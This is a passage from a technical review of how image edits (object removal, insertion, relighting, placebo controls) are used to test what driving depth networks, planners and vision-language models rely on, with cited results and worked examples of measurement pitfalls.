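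Van Dijk and de Croon did not report results for a shadow-only image of the fridge or the dog. But when they pasted a plain black triangle onto the road, MonoDepth treated it as an obstacle, which suggests that a dark shape can be enough for the network to detect one.

They also varied the dark edge on its own. Removing the inside of a car made little difference to MonoDepth's output, but when the bottom edge was removed, MonoDepth detected only the car's sides, as two thin objects. They then placed a shape on 60 street backgrounds and changed the brightness and thickness of its bottom edge. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was on average within 10% of the estimate for a realistic car. A white edge failed, though it contrasted with the road about as strongly, so darkness mattered more than contrast.

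A black edge even gave a smaller error than a realistic texture, so an artificial shadow can be a stronger cue than the real one it replaces. A tester who adds a solid black shadow to every inserted object may make the network look better than it is.

### Newer networks

The finding about size did not hold for all networks. Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021) repeated the pasting test in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, using M3D-RPN and CenterNet, two detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car. The detectors' distance estimates changed with both size and position, but more with size. One likely reason is that such detectors learn from labelled boxes that include each car's height, which makes the size formula easier to learn.

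Lian and colleagues also found that pasting cars into images lowered detection scores even when the cars' size and position agreed. M3D-RPN's score fell from 54.3 to 35.2 out of 100, and CenterNet's from 49.9 to 36.2. Most of the loss came from wrong distance estimates, but the detectors also misjudged the pasted cars' dimensions, which they hardly did when the researchers rescaled or cropped whole images. Missing shadows, cut-out edges or unfamiliar surroundings could each be responsible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

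Several later papers on depth networks build on the 2019 finding without replicating it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, tried to weaken the networks' reliance on vertical position by training on images that join the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. *GenDepth* (2023) argues that ignoring vertical position is neither possible nor desirable in driving, because size cannot indicate depth where the image contains no recognisable object.

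The shadow finding comes from MonoDepth alone, and there seems to be no published repeat of the fridge-and-dog test on a newer network. The closest work is *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small classifier on the internal features of each of 20 vision models to predict, among other things, whether a given shadow belongs to a given object. Depth Anything V2, a much more recent depth network than MonoDepth, had the best average over six such tasks. This shows that its features contain information about shadows, but not that its distance estimates depend on them, because *DepthCues* did not add or remove any shadows. Researchers who test a current driving network therefore have to check that network for shadow effects.

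### When the object goes and its shadow stays

Removing an object can leave the opposite mismatch, a shadow without an object. A mask usually follows the outline of the pedestrian or car, so an ordinary inpainting tool keeps the shadow as part of the background. It also keeps reflections on a wet road and headlamp light on the asphalt.

Artifacts can increase or decrease a measured effect, but a leftover shadow will usually decrease it. The shadow preserves some of the evidence for the removed object, so the network's output stays closer to what it was before the edit. If a planner resembles MonoDepth in relying on the shadow as evidence of an obstacle, it will keep braking after the pedestrian is removed, and the researcher may conclude that the pedestrian didn't matter to it.

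Reflections can have a similar effect. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) shows a driving depth network treating a lamppost's reflection on a rain-soaked road as an object and assigning it a distance.

The simplest way to remove a leftover shadow or reflection is to widen the mask. This works for the dark strip under a car, but less well for a pedestrian's long shadow in low sun or a reflection some distance from its object. A wider mask also means that the tool must generate more of the road.

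### Removing an object together with its effects

Effect-aware removal tools take a mask of the object alone and locate its shadow and reflection automatically. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, ObjectClear, and *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster one. Both are trained on pairs of images, predict a region larger than the mask, and restore the original background outside that region.

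To make training pairs, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed camera to photograph 2,878 scenes with and without one object, such as a pedestrian or vehicle. The photograph without the object is a real x*. Subtracting one photograph from the other gives a mask of the pixels the object affects, including its shadow and reflection.

They added 10,000 composite images by pasting the photographed objects, with their shadows, onto new backgrounds. To transfer a shadow, they calculated what fraction of the light it removes at each pixel. A shadow that darkens a patch of road from 100 to 60 removes 40% of the light, so the composite darkens the new surface by 40% too. Some composites contain several objects lit from the same direction, which trains the tool to remove one object's shadow and leave its neighbour's alone, as it would need to on a crowded pavement.

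Zhou and colleagues trained OSOR on far more pairs, about 280,000, but took them from an existing collection of automatically produced image edits. They kept a pair only if the change was confined to one area and matched the object named in the editing instruction. This removes many bad examples, but some of the "after" images are still not photographs, and the tool may learn to imitate their artifacts.

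ObjectClear predicts the region an object affects by computing attention maps while it rebuilds the image. These maps indicate how strongly each location relates to the object. The model is trained to give high attention inside a mask of the object and its shadow, and low attention outside it. In use, it received only the object's outline, and its final map covered 97% of the true region on average.

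OSOR has an additional output that estimates, for each location, how much of the original to replace, from 0 to 1. During training it often receives masks that are too small, while the training score still covers the whole affected region, so it can't do well by leaving the shadow alone. With one version of the tool, an object-only mask originally scored 0.73 decibels (dB) lower than a mask that included the shadow. After Zhou and colleagues added this output, the gap was 0.06 dB. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios,

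PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the edited image and the real photograph without the object. Higher is better.

To restore the background, ObjectClear slightly blurs its attention map and uses it as a mask to blend the generated image with the original photograph. Inpainting uses the same formula to copy back the original pixels, but here the mask is predicted, has soft edges and includes the shadow, so the shadow isn't copied back with the background.

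OSOR blends earlier, in the compressed latent, and then decodes the result, so its background still passes through the autoencoder and loses fine detail. This probably explains part of its lower structural similarity to the true photographs on RORD-Val, a set of real image pairs. The SDXL version scored 0.683 and the FLUX version 0.818, against 0.850 for ObjectClear. A researcher who uses OSOR on driving images should blend again in the original pixels afterwards.

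### How well the removal tools score

On the 163 test pairs from its own collection, ObjectClear reached 33.0 dB, against 29.1 dB for the next-best tool, OmniPaint. On RORD-Val it reached 26.2 dB, against 24.4 dB for the next-best tool. It ranked second to OmniPaint on 302 ordinary photographs that have no true "after" picture. The score there measures how well the filled region matches its surroundings. In side-by-side comparisons, thirty volunteers preferred ObjectClear to each of four other tools.

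Most of the gain in decibels comes from restoring the background. When Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time, guided attention raised the score from 27.3 to 27.6 dB, composite images raised it to 28.0, and blending raised it to 32.8. They also added the same kind of blending to several rival tools, using the true masks. The best of these reached 25.2 dB on RORD-Val, only 1 dB behind ObjectClear.

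Zhou and colleagues compared OSOR with ObjectClear on six benchmarks, giving both tools object-only masks. The table shows the FLUX version of OSOR.

| Benchmark | ObjectClear (dB) | OSOR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| RORD-Val | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| RemovalBench | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| OmniPaint-Bench | 23.5 | 24.9 |
| CORNE-Val | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| AnimeEraseBench | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| TextEraseBench | 29.7 | 32.0 |

Zhou and colleagues built the last three benchmarks themselves, and two of those consist of anime pictures and text overlays, which provide little evidence about performance on street scenes. On the other benchmarks, OSOR and ObjectClear perform similarly. OSOR's clear advantage is speed. It takes about 1 second per image, while ObjectClear takes 6 to 10, which matters when editing thousands of driving frames.

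These scores are also a weak check on leftover shadows. Suppose a tool leaves a shadow that covers 1% of the image and is 20 brightness levels too dark on a scale of 0 to 255. The shadow adds 4 to the average squared error, which is already about 32 at 33.0 dB, so the score drops by only half a decibel. A person would probably notice the shadow, and a network like MonoDepth might treat it as an obstacle. Researchers should therefore choose a tool with a good average score and also inspect the ground where the object stood.

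A good effect-aware edit also makes the four-image test easy to run on removals. The original photograph has both the object and its shadow, and the cleaned image has neither. Copying only the object's pixels from the original into the cleaned image gives the object without its shadow, and copying only the shadow's pixels gives the shadow without the object. The shadow needs a soft mask, or the copying will leave a visible edge. Running the network on all four images shows how much of its response depends on the shadow.

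### Lighting an inserted object

An inserted object must be lit like the rest of the scene and affect the light around it. Its bright side must face the sun or the street lamp, and its colours must suit the time of day and the weather. Its shadow must fall in the same direction as the other shadows, be equally soft, and meet the object where it touches the road. On a wet road, the object also needs a reflection. *LightHarmony3D* (2026) points out that measuring these errors exactly requires images of the scene with and without the object under identical light.

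In *R3D2*, Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to add the missing light and shadow to cars inserted into driving scenes. They reconstructed recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, then replaced the real cars with generated copies in the same positions. The copies lacked proper shadows, but the original photographs showed how the cars and shadows should look, so the model learned from each pair how to correct an insertion. The model processes about 13 images per second.

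The correction reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 30.0 to 10.6 on crops around the inserted vehicles. This score compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. A reconstruction with the original cars in place scored 9.0. PSNR improved much less, from 19.4 to 20.5 dB, while that reconstruction reached 27.9 dB. The corrected cars therefore look plausible but still differ from the original ones, partly because the generated copies don't match them exactly.

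Such scores measure realism, not how a perception network responds. It is hard to find a driving study that inserts the same objects with and without correct lighting and measures the difference in a detector or planner. *3D Copy-Paste* (2023) comes closest, but it uses indoor scenes and inserts objects for training instead of testing. Training on images with physically plausible insertions improved a 3D detector, and the paper examined how the location and lighting of the inserted objects affected the result.

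*MADrive* (2025) replaces cars in reconstructed driving scenes. It adjusts each new car to the estimated light of the scene, but puts a plain black plane under the wheels and treats a shadow based on the sun's position as nonessential. This may be fine for appearance, but MonoDepth responded most strongly to a thick black strip at the base of an object, so a researcher who tests a network on such images should also run it on the black plane without the car.

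## What if the edited scene contradicts itself?

An edited image can have correct shadows, light and texture and still show something that could not have happened, because the rest of the network's input comes from the unedited scene.

Suppose a car is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane road, behind a lead car that is slowing for a queue. Over the last 1.6 seconds its own speed has fallen from 12 to 8 m/s, and the network plans to stop. A researcher erases the lead car from the current front-camera image, and the result is exactly what a real photograph of the empty lane would show. Four kinds of evidence for the lead car remain:

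- The cars in the lanes on either side are still queuing.
- A second forward camera, with a narrower view, still shows the lead car.
- Earlier frames still contain it, so it seems to vanish between one frame and the next.
- The recorded speed still shows braking at 2.5 m/s², with nothing in the lane to brake for.

If the plan doesn't change after the edit, the test can't show whether the network ignored the lead car all along, or relied on it in the original scene and then inferred the same action from the remaining evidence in the edited one. A careful human driver might also slow down in an empty lane between two stationary queues.

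Splitting the change into an object effect and an editing effect doesn't help here. The editing effect is zero because the edited image equals x*. The object effect is defined with all other inputs held fixed, so the network receives the same contradictory evidence alongside x*. The object effect is also zero, but this only means that removing the car from one image makes no difference while the other inputs still indicate that it is there.

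An unchanged plan can also be correct when the edited scene doesn't contradict itself. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Agents* that if two pedestrians block a car's path, removing one has no influence on the car. Likewise, erasing a lead car may reveal the next car in the queue a few metres beyond it. In such cases, a researcher who removes one object at a time will rate each as unimportant.

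### Removing the object everywhere

Manalu and colleagues removed the object from every camera view and frame in which it was visible, including earlier frames. For Alpamayo-1.5, this took 1,332 masks for 157 objects, about eight per object. Panda and colleagues instead gave the network a single front-camera still and blanked the other cameras. This prevents views and frames from disagreeing, but leaves most of the visual input black. In both tests, the network still received the car's recorded motion.

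Manalu and colleagues found that after an object was removed, the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned it, but its path sometimes stayed about the same. They interpret this as a disconnect between reasoning and action. Another possible explanation is that the car had been braking for the object, and the path continues that braking while the text describes the road as it now looks. This would explain unchanged speed better than unchanged steering, so it fits the example they show, a sideways move, less well.

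Some planners keep an internal list of detected objects, so a researcher can delete an object from the list without editing the image. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a planner called SparseDrive. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as objects that could not. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a relevant one did. Inpainting can't explain this, since no pixels changed. But the planner also receives the car's own motion separately, so if a lead car were deleted, the input would still show any braking the car had done in response to it.

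Roelofs and colleagues studied forecasting networks that receive the positions of road users over time instead of images. They asked people to mark every road user who influenced the driver, then deleted all the others at every time step. The forecast error in a scene changed by an average of 25–38% of its original size, although the deleted road users should not have mattered. But the deletions removed about 87% of the road users, which left the streets unusually empty, and the forecasts changed less when fewer were removed. A deletion can therefore be consistent over time and still produce an unfamiliar scene.

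### How much planners rely on the car's own motion

The braking record is probably the most troublesome of the four kinds of evidence because many planners depend on it heavily. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists two related shortcuts learned planners pick up: copying the human driver's previous action and relying on the car's current speed and acceleration (its "ego status").

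The best-known evidence comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They altered the inputs of VAD, a planner tested on nuScenes, and measured how far its path was from the human driver's.

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human path (m) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 |
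| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 |

A small network that received only ego status and a driving command, with no images, scored 0.35 m. Much of this result reflects the dataset, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. The distances also understate how much the cameras mattered. With blank images, the share of VAD's paths that hit the kerb rose from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the share that hit other road users rose from 0.33% to 0.54%.

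Newer benchmarks were meant to prevent this shortcut, with mixed success. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, which gave it information about the road layout but none about current traffic. The planner still scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which simulates four seconds of driving, compared with 93.7 with its cameras. When it stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, its ego status usually showed that the car was already braking. In scenes where it avoided a lead car, ego status alone worked about as well. Erasing the lead car from such a scene might therefore have little effect on the plan. The drop in score was much larger on two benchmarks where the planner has to keep driving and its own actions determine its later inputs.

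In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time from Alpamayo-1.5, a current vision-language-action model, on 120 recorded clips. Removing the motion history shifted the plan forwards or backwards about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve on 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks. The cameras had much more relative influence on steering.

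Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found a partly different result for the same model. They blocked its access to the images, the motion history or the written reasoning, in all combinations. The images and motion history determined the path, while the reasoning had no visible effect. Blocking the images made the path badly wrong even when the motion history was available, while blocking the history did less damage. They tested only one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light, so Cercola and colleagues' ranking has more support. Both experiments also create contradictions of their own, such as black images from a moving car, which may cause some of the shift in the path.

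*CausalDriveBench* includes a larger test with the same ambiguity as the erased lead car. It describes a change in words, such as the light turning red, and asks the model for a new path. A model called Orion kept essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases. But Chembu and colleagues note that the images and motion history still showed the original scene. Orion may have failed to interpret the description, or it may have followed the images instead.

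Leaving speed out of the input doesn't remove the problem, because a video also reveals how the car is moving. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, a planner that receives only video, on a single frame repeated several times. Its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle ahead, presumably because an unchanging view suggests a parked car. A researcher who edits one frame and repeats it to fill the video may therefore be unintentionally testing how the planner behaves when the car is stationary.

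Designers have tried to weaken this dependence. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that processes the scene and the car's motion separately, and tests it by altering the reported speed. Guo and colleagues mention two planners whose training sometimes hides the lead vehicle or the car's own motion. Such networks may respond less to a leftover braking record, but a researcher would have to check each one.

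### Impossible layouts

Inserting or moving an object can make a single image contradict itself. A car pasted too high appears to float, and a network that judges distance by where an object meets the ground, as MonoDepth does, will place the car further away than its size implies.

Overlapping cars are harder to notice. If one car occupies the lane from 14 to 18.5 m ahead and an editor adds another with its rear bumper at 16 m, the nearer car hides part of the farther one, as it would in a real queue. Every pixel can look right even though the two cars occupy the same piece of road.

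A scene with a car facing the wrong way is rare but possible, because wrong-way drivers exist. If the researcher meant to add ordinary traffic, though, the network may brake for an apparent head-on collision, and the result will wrongly suggest that it overreacts to ordinary cars.

An inserted object can also change what a network detects elsewhere in the image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects from some photographs into others. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at one. Its detections of objects the elephant didn't touch also changed. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

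They then pasted objects into 29 images at a dense grid of positions and compared the detections of the original objects before and after. A position counted as affected if the old and new detections overlapped by less than half on average.

| Positions included | Share affected (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7 |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5 |

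Most of the disruption therefore came from covering things up, but some occurred without any overlap. With a much stricter threshold that counts even slight shifts of a detection box, the share without overlap rose to 22.4%.

Unfamiliar combinations, such as an elephant in a living room, can't be the whole explanation, because copying an object to another place in the same photograph had similar effects. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest other causes, including the abrupt edges of pasted objects and the way detectors mix in features from outside an object's outline. They didn't paste in a meaningless patch with the same edges, so the experiment doesn't show how much the edges contributed. The detectors are also old, but the same problem could affect driving tests. If a planner slows down after someone inserts a parked van, it may be responding to the van itself, or the van may have changed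 how the planner perceives a cyclist on the other side of the road.

### How OCTET keeps scenes plausible

Some editors change a description of the scene's layout instead of the image's pixels. OCTET, by Zemni and colleagues, represents a street scene as 40 "blobs", each of which tends to correspond to one element, such as a car or a stretch of road. Each blob has a position, size, aspect ratio and rotation, and a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A generator trained on real driving photographs turns the blobs into an image.

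OCTET first finds blobs that reproduce the original photograph. It then searches for new blobs z that minimise

(decision loss) + λ · Σₖ (|φₖ − φₖ⁰| + |ψₖ − ψₖ⁰|),

where φₖ is the layout of blob k, ψₖ is its appearance, and the superscript 0 marks the original values. The decision loss is low when the driving network gives the target answer, such as "stop" instead of "go". The sum penalises every change in absolute value, which favours changing a few things and leaving the rest alone. A user can also restrict the search to one object.

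The generator helps make the new scene plausible because it has learned what streets look like, and the penalty helps by keeping the scene close to the original. This often works, and OCTET produces informative changes such as moving parked cars closer, turning on brake lights or adding a lane marking. In a study with 40 people, those who had seen OCTET's images correctly predicted a classifier's outputs on new scenes 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for those who had not. Zemni and colleagues had also planted a flaw in the classifier that let cars on the left affect its output for turning right. When describing the classifier, 65% of the people who had seen the images mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

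Nothing in the formula prevents collisions, wrong headings or breaches of road rules. A blob's rotation is only the tilt of an ellipse in the image, not the direction in which a car faces. The penalty can even make a scene less consistent. Moving a car from 14 m to 7 m away means doubling both its size and its distance below the horizon, and the formula penalizes both changes. If enlarging the car is enough to flip the decision, the penalty favors enlarging it without moving it. The generator may still draw something sensible, since it was trained on consistent scenes, but it can't be relied on to do so for a layout unlike any in its training data.

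Other road users raise a similar difficulty. In one example, OCTET added a second car with its brake lights on, and the classifier's answer changed to "stop". Zemni and colleagues call this unexpected. The change could reflect a flaw in the classifier or a reasonable inference that traffic ahead is stopping. An earlier method, STEEX, avoids impossible arrangements by keeping the layout fixed and changing only appearance, but it can't be used to test whether an object's position matters.

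### What should stay fixed?

Researchers differ in how much of a scene they change when they edit it. Changing only one object isolates a cause but can leave a scene that could never occur. If they also update everything that depends on that object, the scene becomes plausible again, but several causes have changed at once.

For the lead car, let I₁ and I₀ be the complete camera input with and without it, e₁ the recorded braking, and e₀ the motion history of a car that never braked. The total effect of the lead car's absence splits into two parts:

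f(I₀, e₀) − f(I₁, e₁) = [f(I₀, e₁) − f(I₁, e₁)] + [f(I₀, e₀) − f(I₀, e₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of no longer seeing the car, and the second is the effect of no longer having braked for it. Tests that keep the recorded motion measure only the first effect.

The following invented figures show why this matters. They give the speed, in m/s, that two networks plan to reach in three seconds.

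| Camera input | Motion history | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | Braking | 2 | 2 |
| No lead car | Braking | 2 | 2 |
| Lead car | Steady | 3 | 12 |
| No lead car | Steady | 12 | 12 |

Erasing the lead car changes neither plan with the braking history. With the steady history, network A depends strongly on the lead car, while network B only continues its current motion. Both steady scenes are also possible, because a driver may not have started braking yet. A researcher can therefore avoid much of the dispute by testing moments before braking starts. Choosing these moments from recordings or a simulator is safer than altering only the speed, because earlier video frames would still show the braking.

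Cercola and colleagues built pairs of this kind in the CARLA simulator. The two scenes in each pair had the same motion history, and their images differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle ahead, so the history could not reveal whether the obstacle was there. Alpamayo-1.5's planned paths ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual features, so the failure wasn't due to missing visual information, though the planner may not have used that information.

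Updating everything is much harder. If the car had stayed at 12 m/s for the last 1.6 seconds instead of slowing to 8, it would now be 3.2 m further along the road. Every camera would have a different view, and the neighbouring drivers might have acted differently too. The new history is also a guess because, as Chembu and colleagues note, recordings can't show what the human driver would have done.

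| What changes | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The object in one image | Does the network respond to this view, given all its other evidence? | Other views and earlier frames may still show the object |
| The object in every camera and frame | Does seeing the object add anything to the recorded motion? | The car may be braking for no visible reason |
| The object and everything it influenced | How would the network drive if the object had never been there? | Several causes change, and the alternative history is a guess |
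| The object's behaviour from now on | How does the network respond as events develop? | It requires a simulator |

Cercola and colleagues also ran a test of the last kind. In 38 reconstructed drives, a lead car either continued along its recorded path or stopped at a point on that path. The network replanned repeatedly, so its motion history came to reflect its own responses. In 24 of the drives, avoiding the stopped car required braking. The network slowed by about 2 m/s compared with when the lead car kept going, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of those 24 drives. Leftover evidence of an erased car can't explain this result, because the test didn't erase any cars.

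Such situations are hard to find in recordings because human drivers usually brake long before there is any danger. Cercola and colleagues found only a few nuScenes frames in which the car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

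## How can the effect of the edit be separated from the effect of the object?

A researcher can't compute the editing effect directly without x*, the real photograph of the changed scene, but can estimate it from edits that should make no difference. A control edit, or placebo edit, uses the same tool as the real edit but doesn't change the relevant content. If inpainting a patch of empty kerb changes the planned speed as much as removing a pedestrian did, the pedestrian result is little evidence that the network was responding to the pedestrian.

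Artifacts enter at different steps of an edit, so no single control catches them all.

| Control | What a change in output reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the unedited image again | Randomness in the network's own sampling | Every artifact |
| Encode and decode the image without a mask | Sensitivity to lost grain and fine detail | Faults in the fill and at its border |
| Inpaint an empty region of similar size | Sensitivity to smears, smooth patches and borders | Shadows and other remains of a removed object |
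| Repeat the removal with new random seeds | Dependence on what the tool happened to invent | Faults that recur every time |
| Repeat the removal with a different tool | Traces peculiar to one tool | Traces that both tools leave |

The editing tool's random seed determines what it paints, and the driving network's random seed determines which path it samples. A researcher should change one seed while holding the other fixed. Some tools, including LaMa and Telea's method, have no seed and always paint the same fill, so repeating the edit with them adds no information.

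If the output varies a lot between fills, the result depends on a guess about what was behind the object. Little variation is weaker evidence, because a tool can make the same mistake every time. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) compares generated driving videos with the true outcome from a simulated town. On one measure, direct prediction with Vista, one of the video generators it tests, varied very little across five seeds but reproduced only 0.377 to 0.388 of the true change.

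Even an edit meant to restore an image can change a network's output. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) damaged parts of images, repaired them with diffusion inpainting and gave both versions to an unchanged captioning model. Some captions of repaired images named the wrong objects or attributes, although the repairs looked coherent. The inpainting tool had no access to the content it was replacing, so some of these captions may correctly describe content that the repair had changed.

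### A placebo test on two models

Mohammad and Younis measured the effect of placebo edits on two small vision-language models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and Qwen2-VL-2B. They used 99 items, each a photograph with a question about whether it contained a certain object. In one version of the photograph, LaMa erased every labelled instance of that object. In each of two placebo versions, it filled in an object-sized patch of background that overlapped no labelled object.

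They measured the change in the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Each range below covers the two models.

| Edit | Question | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo (average of two) | Is the object there? | 0.32–0.41 |
| Object erased | Is the object there? | 2.8–3.8 |
| Object erased | Is the scene indoors? | 0.17–0.26 |

A downward shift of 0.4 would lower the probability of a "yes" from 50% to 40%, while a shift of 3.3 would lower it to 4%. Artifacts like those from the placebo edit therefore explain little of the response to erasing the object.

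The indoor question is a different type of control, which keeps the edited image and its artifacts but uses a question whose answer hardly depends on the object. The small shift shows that the edit did not disturb the models' answers in general. But a model can recognize an indoor scene from almost any part of the picture, so a smear may not affect this answer even if it would affect the answer to a question about the smeared area. Researchers can't change the question for a planner, but they can check a part of the plan that the object shouldn't affect, such as the steering on a straight road after they remove a lead car.

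Both models give identical results when run again on the same image, so none of the placebo shift is sampling noise. The two placebo edits of an image had similar effects, differing by only 0.14 to 0.18. If the effects had been unrelated and centered on zero, they would have differed by about twice the size of their average, or 0.6 to 0.8. Much of the shift was therefore common to both edits, and averaging over more placebo edits would not remove that part.

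A placebo shift a tenth as large as the main effect suggests that the edit explains little of that effect, but the edit could still explain smaller effects. An object whose removal shifts the log-odds by 0.4 can't be distinguished from a patch of background in this test. Studies that rank every object in a street have the same problem, since most of the objects probably have small effects.

Placebo edits also can't detect an incomplete removal, because they don't remove an object. Mohammad and Younis's detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 images. Their main measure is the probability of a wrong answer about the erased object minus the probability of a wrong answer about an unrelated object that is also absent. Dropping the 20 images lowered the average over 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, so the leftovers had made the models look more misled by context than they were. The models'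 ranking hardly changed.

### Editing next to the object

A placebo edit elsewhere in the image may have less effect than the same edit where the object was. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with an unusually full set of controls. The researchers asked models whether a medical image showed a lesion, such as a polyp. In one version, an inpainting tool had filled the lesion, and in another it had filled a region of the same shape elsewhere.

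Their score is the share of images with the lesion erased for which the model's answer was "no lesion", minus the same share for the control edits. Abstentions count as "no lesion". A model that responds only to traces of editing will give that answer equally often in both cases and score zero, as will a model that always gives the same answer.

Gurram and colleagues then moved the control closer to the lesion. The figures below come from 143 lesions that an early version of their model, MedScope-4B, had found in the original images. They made all the edits with LaMa.

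| Edit | Lesion denied (%) |
|---|---|
| Same shape filled elsewhere | 4.2 |
| Ring filled around the intact lesion | 7.7 |
| Lesion erased, then its original pixels pasted back | 7.0 |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6 |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7 |

The model's answers depended mainly on how much of the lesion remained. Editing had a larger effect with Telea's method, and the location of the edit seemed to matter more. The model classified 20.3% of intact lesions as absent after a ring edit and 12.6% after a distant one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 15.4 percentage points, so the true difference could be negligible. If the measured difference is real, the distant control underestimated the editing effect near the lesion by more than a third.

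In a driving image, a ring edit would repaint the road around a lead car and leave the car intact. The ring has to start outside the car's shadow, because a network like MonoDepth may need the shadow to detect the car. Pasting the car back into the cleaned image tests for changes outside its outline. But if the researcher has restored every original pixel outside the outline, this recreates the original photograph.

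Control edits can also be much larger than the edit they are meant to check. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a driving network that compresses each camera frame into 16 short lists of numbers. They removed lead vehicles and inserted pedestrians, and in other images they changed the weather or the light. The compressed description changed strongly after the object edits and comparatively little after the weather and light edits. Turning day into night alters nearly every pixel, so this is good evidence that the network does not simply react to the amount of editing. It doesn't rule out a reaction to local smears from the object edits, since a change of weather may not leave such smears. Rain and darkness are also imperfect controls, because a good driver may slow down for them.

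### Changing the inpainting tool

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* tested whether its results depended on the editing tool. It had removed objects one at a time from 307 scenes, producing 1,306 edited images, and collected descriptions of every image from people and 19 models. It defined the most important object in a scene as the one whose removal changed the descriptions most. The models' most important object matched that of a group of people in 57% to 65% of scenes, while a second group of people matched the first in 73%.

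The study made the original edits with Nano Banana 2, then remade all 1,306 with MAT, an older and quite different inpainting tool, using the same masks. With the remade edits, all 19 models still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The models also gave more weight than people did to large, central and eye-catching objects, and less to whether the object was a person, as they had with the original edits.

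However, MAT leaves visible faults in some images, and the study describes no new human trials with these images. If the models were tested on images with faults that weren't in the images people saw, those faults could have contributed to the gap in the repeat test. The shared masks are another limitation, because if a mask leaves out a shadow, neither tool will remove it.

The study also checked for changes outside the masks. These changes correlated only weakly with the size of the removed object (−0.17) and, with one exception, affected models and people to a similar degree, so they don't explain why the models gave so much weight to size.

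Other results depend more on the editing tool. Gurram and colleagues remade the edits for 125 cases and retested several models. With Telea's method, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.560 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.296. With Stable Diffusion, the scores were 0.392 and 0.352. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.264 to 0.040, although the questions and masks were the same and the result of a control edit had already been subtracted from each score.

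### Why a distance needs a baseline

Many driving tests report trajectory displacement, a distance that can't be negative. Random shifts to the left and right therefore raise the average displacement, whereas they would cancel in an average of signed changes.

Let **d** be the measured shift in the end point of the path, with a forward and a sideways component. Suppose **d** = **s** + **e**, where **s** is the systematic change caused by the edit and **e** is independent noise that averages to zero. The squared length of **d** is

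|d|² = |s|² + 2 s·e + |e|².

The middle term averages to zero because **e** does, which leaves

E|d|² = |s|² + E|e|².

When nothing real has changed, **s** is zero but the average squared distance is still E|e|². This is the noise floor.

For a planner that samples its paths, the floor depends on the number of samples. Let V be the average squared distance between a sampled end point and the mean end point. If the researcher samples K paths for each image, with independent seeds, and compares the mean end points, then E|e|² = 2V/K. Panda and colleagues compare mean paths in this way. The invented example below uses V = 0.5 m² and gives the root-mean-square displacement, the square root of E|d|².

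| True shift (m) | Measured, 1 path per image (m) | Measured, 16 paths per image (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 3.0 | 3.16 | 3.01 |

With one path per image, an irrelevant object appears to move the plan by 1 m, and an object with a real effect of 0.3 m looks almost the same. Reporting the plain average distance only reduces the irrelevant object's apparent effect to 0.89 m, if the noise is normally distributed and equally large in both directions. In a scene with twenty irrelevant objects, one of them will still rank first. This noise may be one reason object rankings in Counter-nuScenes changed between seeds.

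The same thing happens with scores that don't involve paths. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* sampled five descriptions of each image before and after an edit and measured how much the two sets differed. Five new descriptions of the unedited image would also differ from the first five, so the score is above zero even without an edit. This matters less for choosing the most important object in a scene, because it raises the score of every object there by roughly the same amount.

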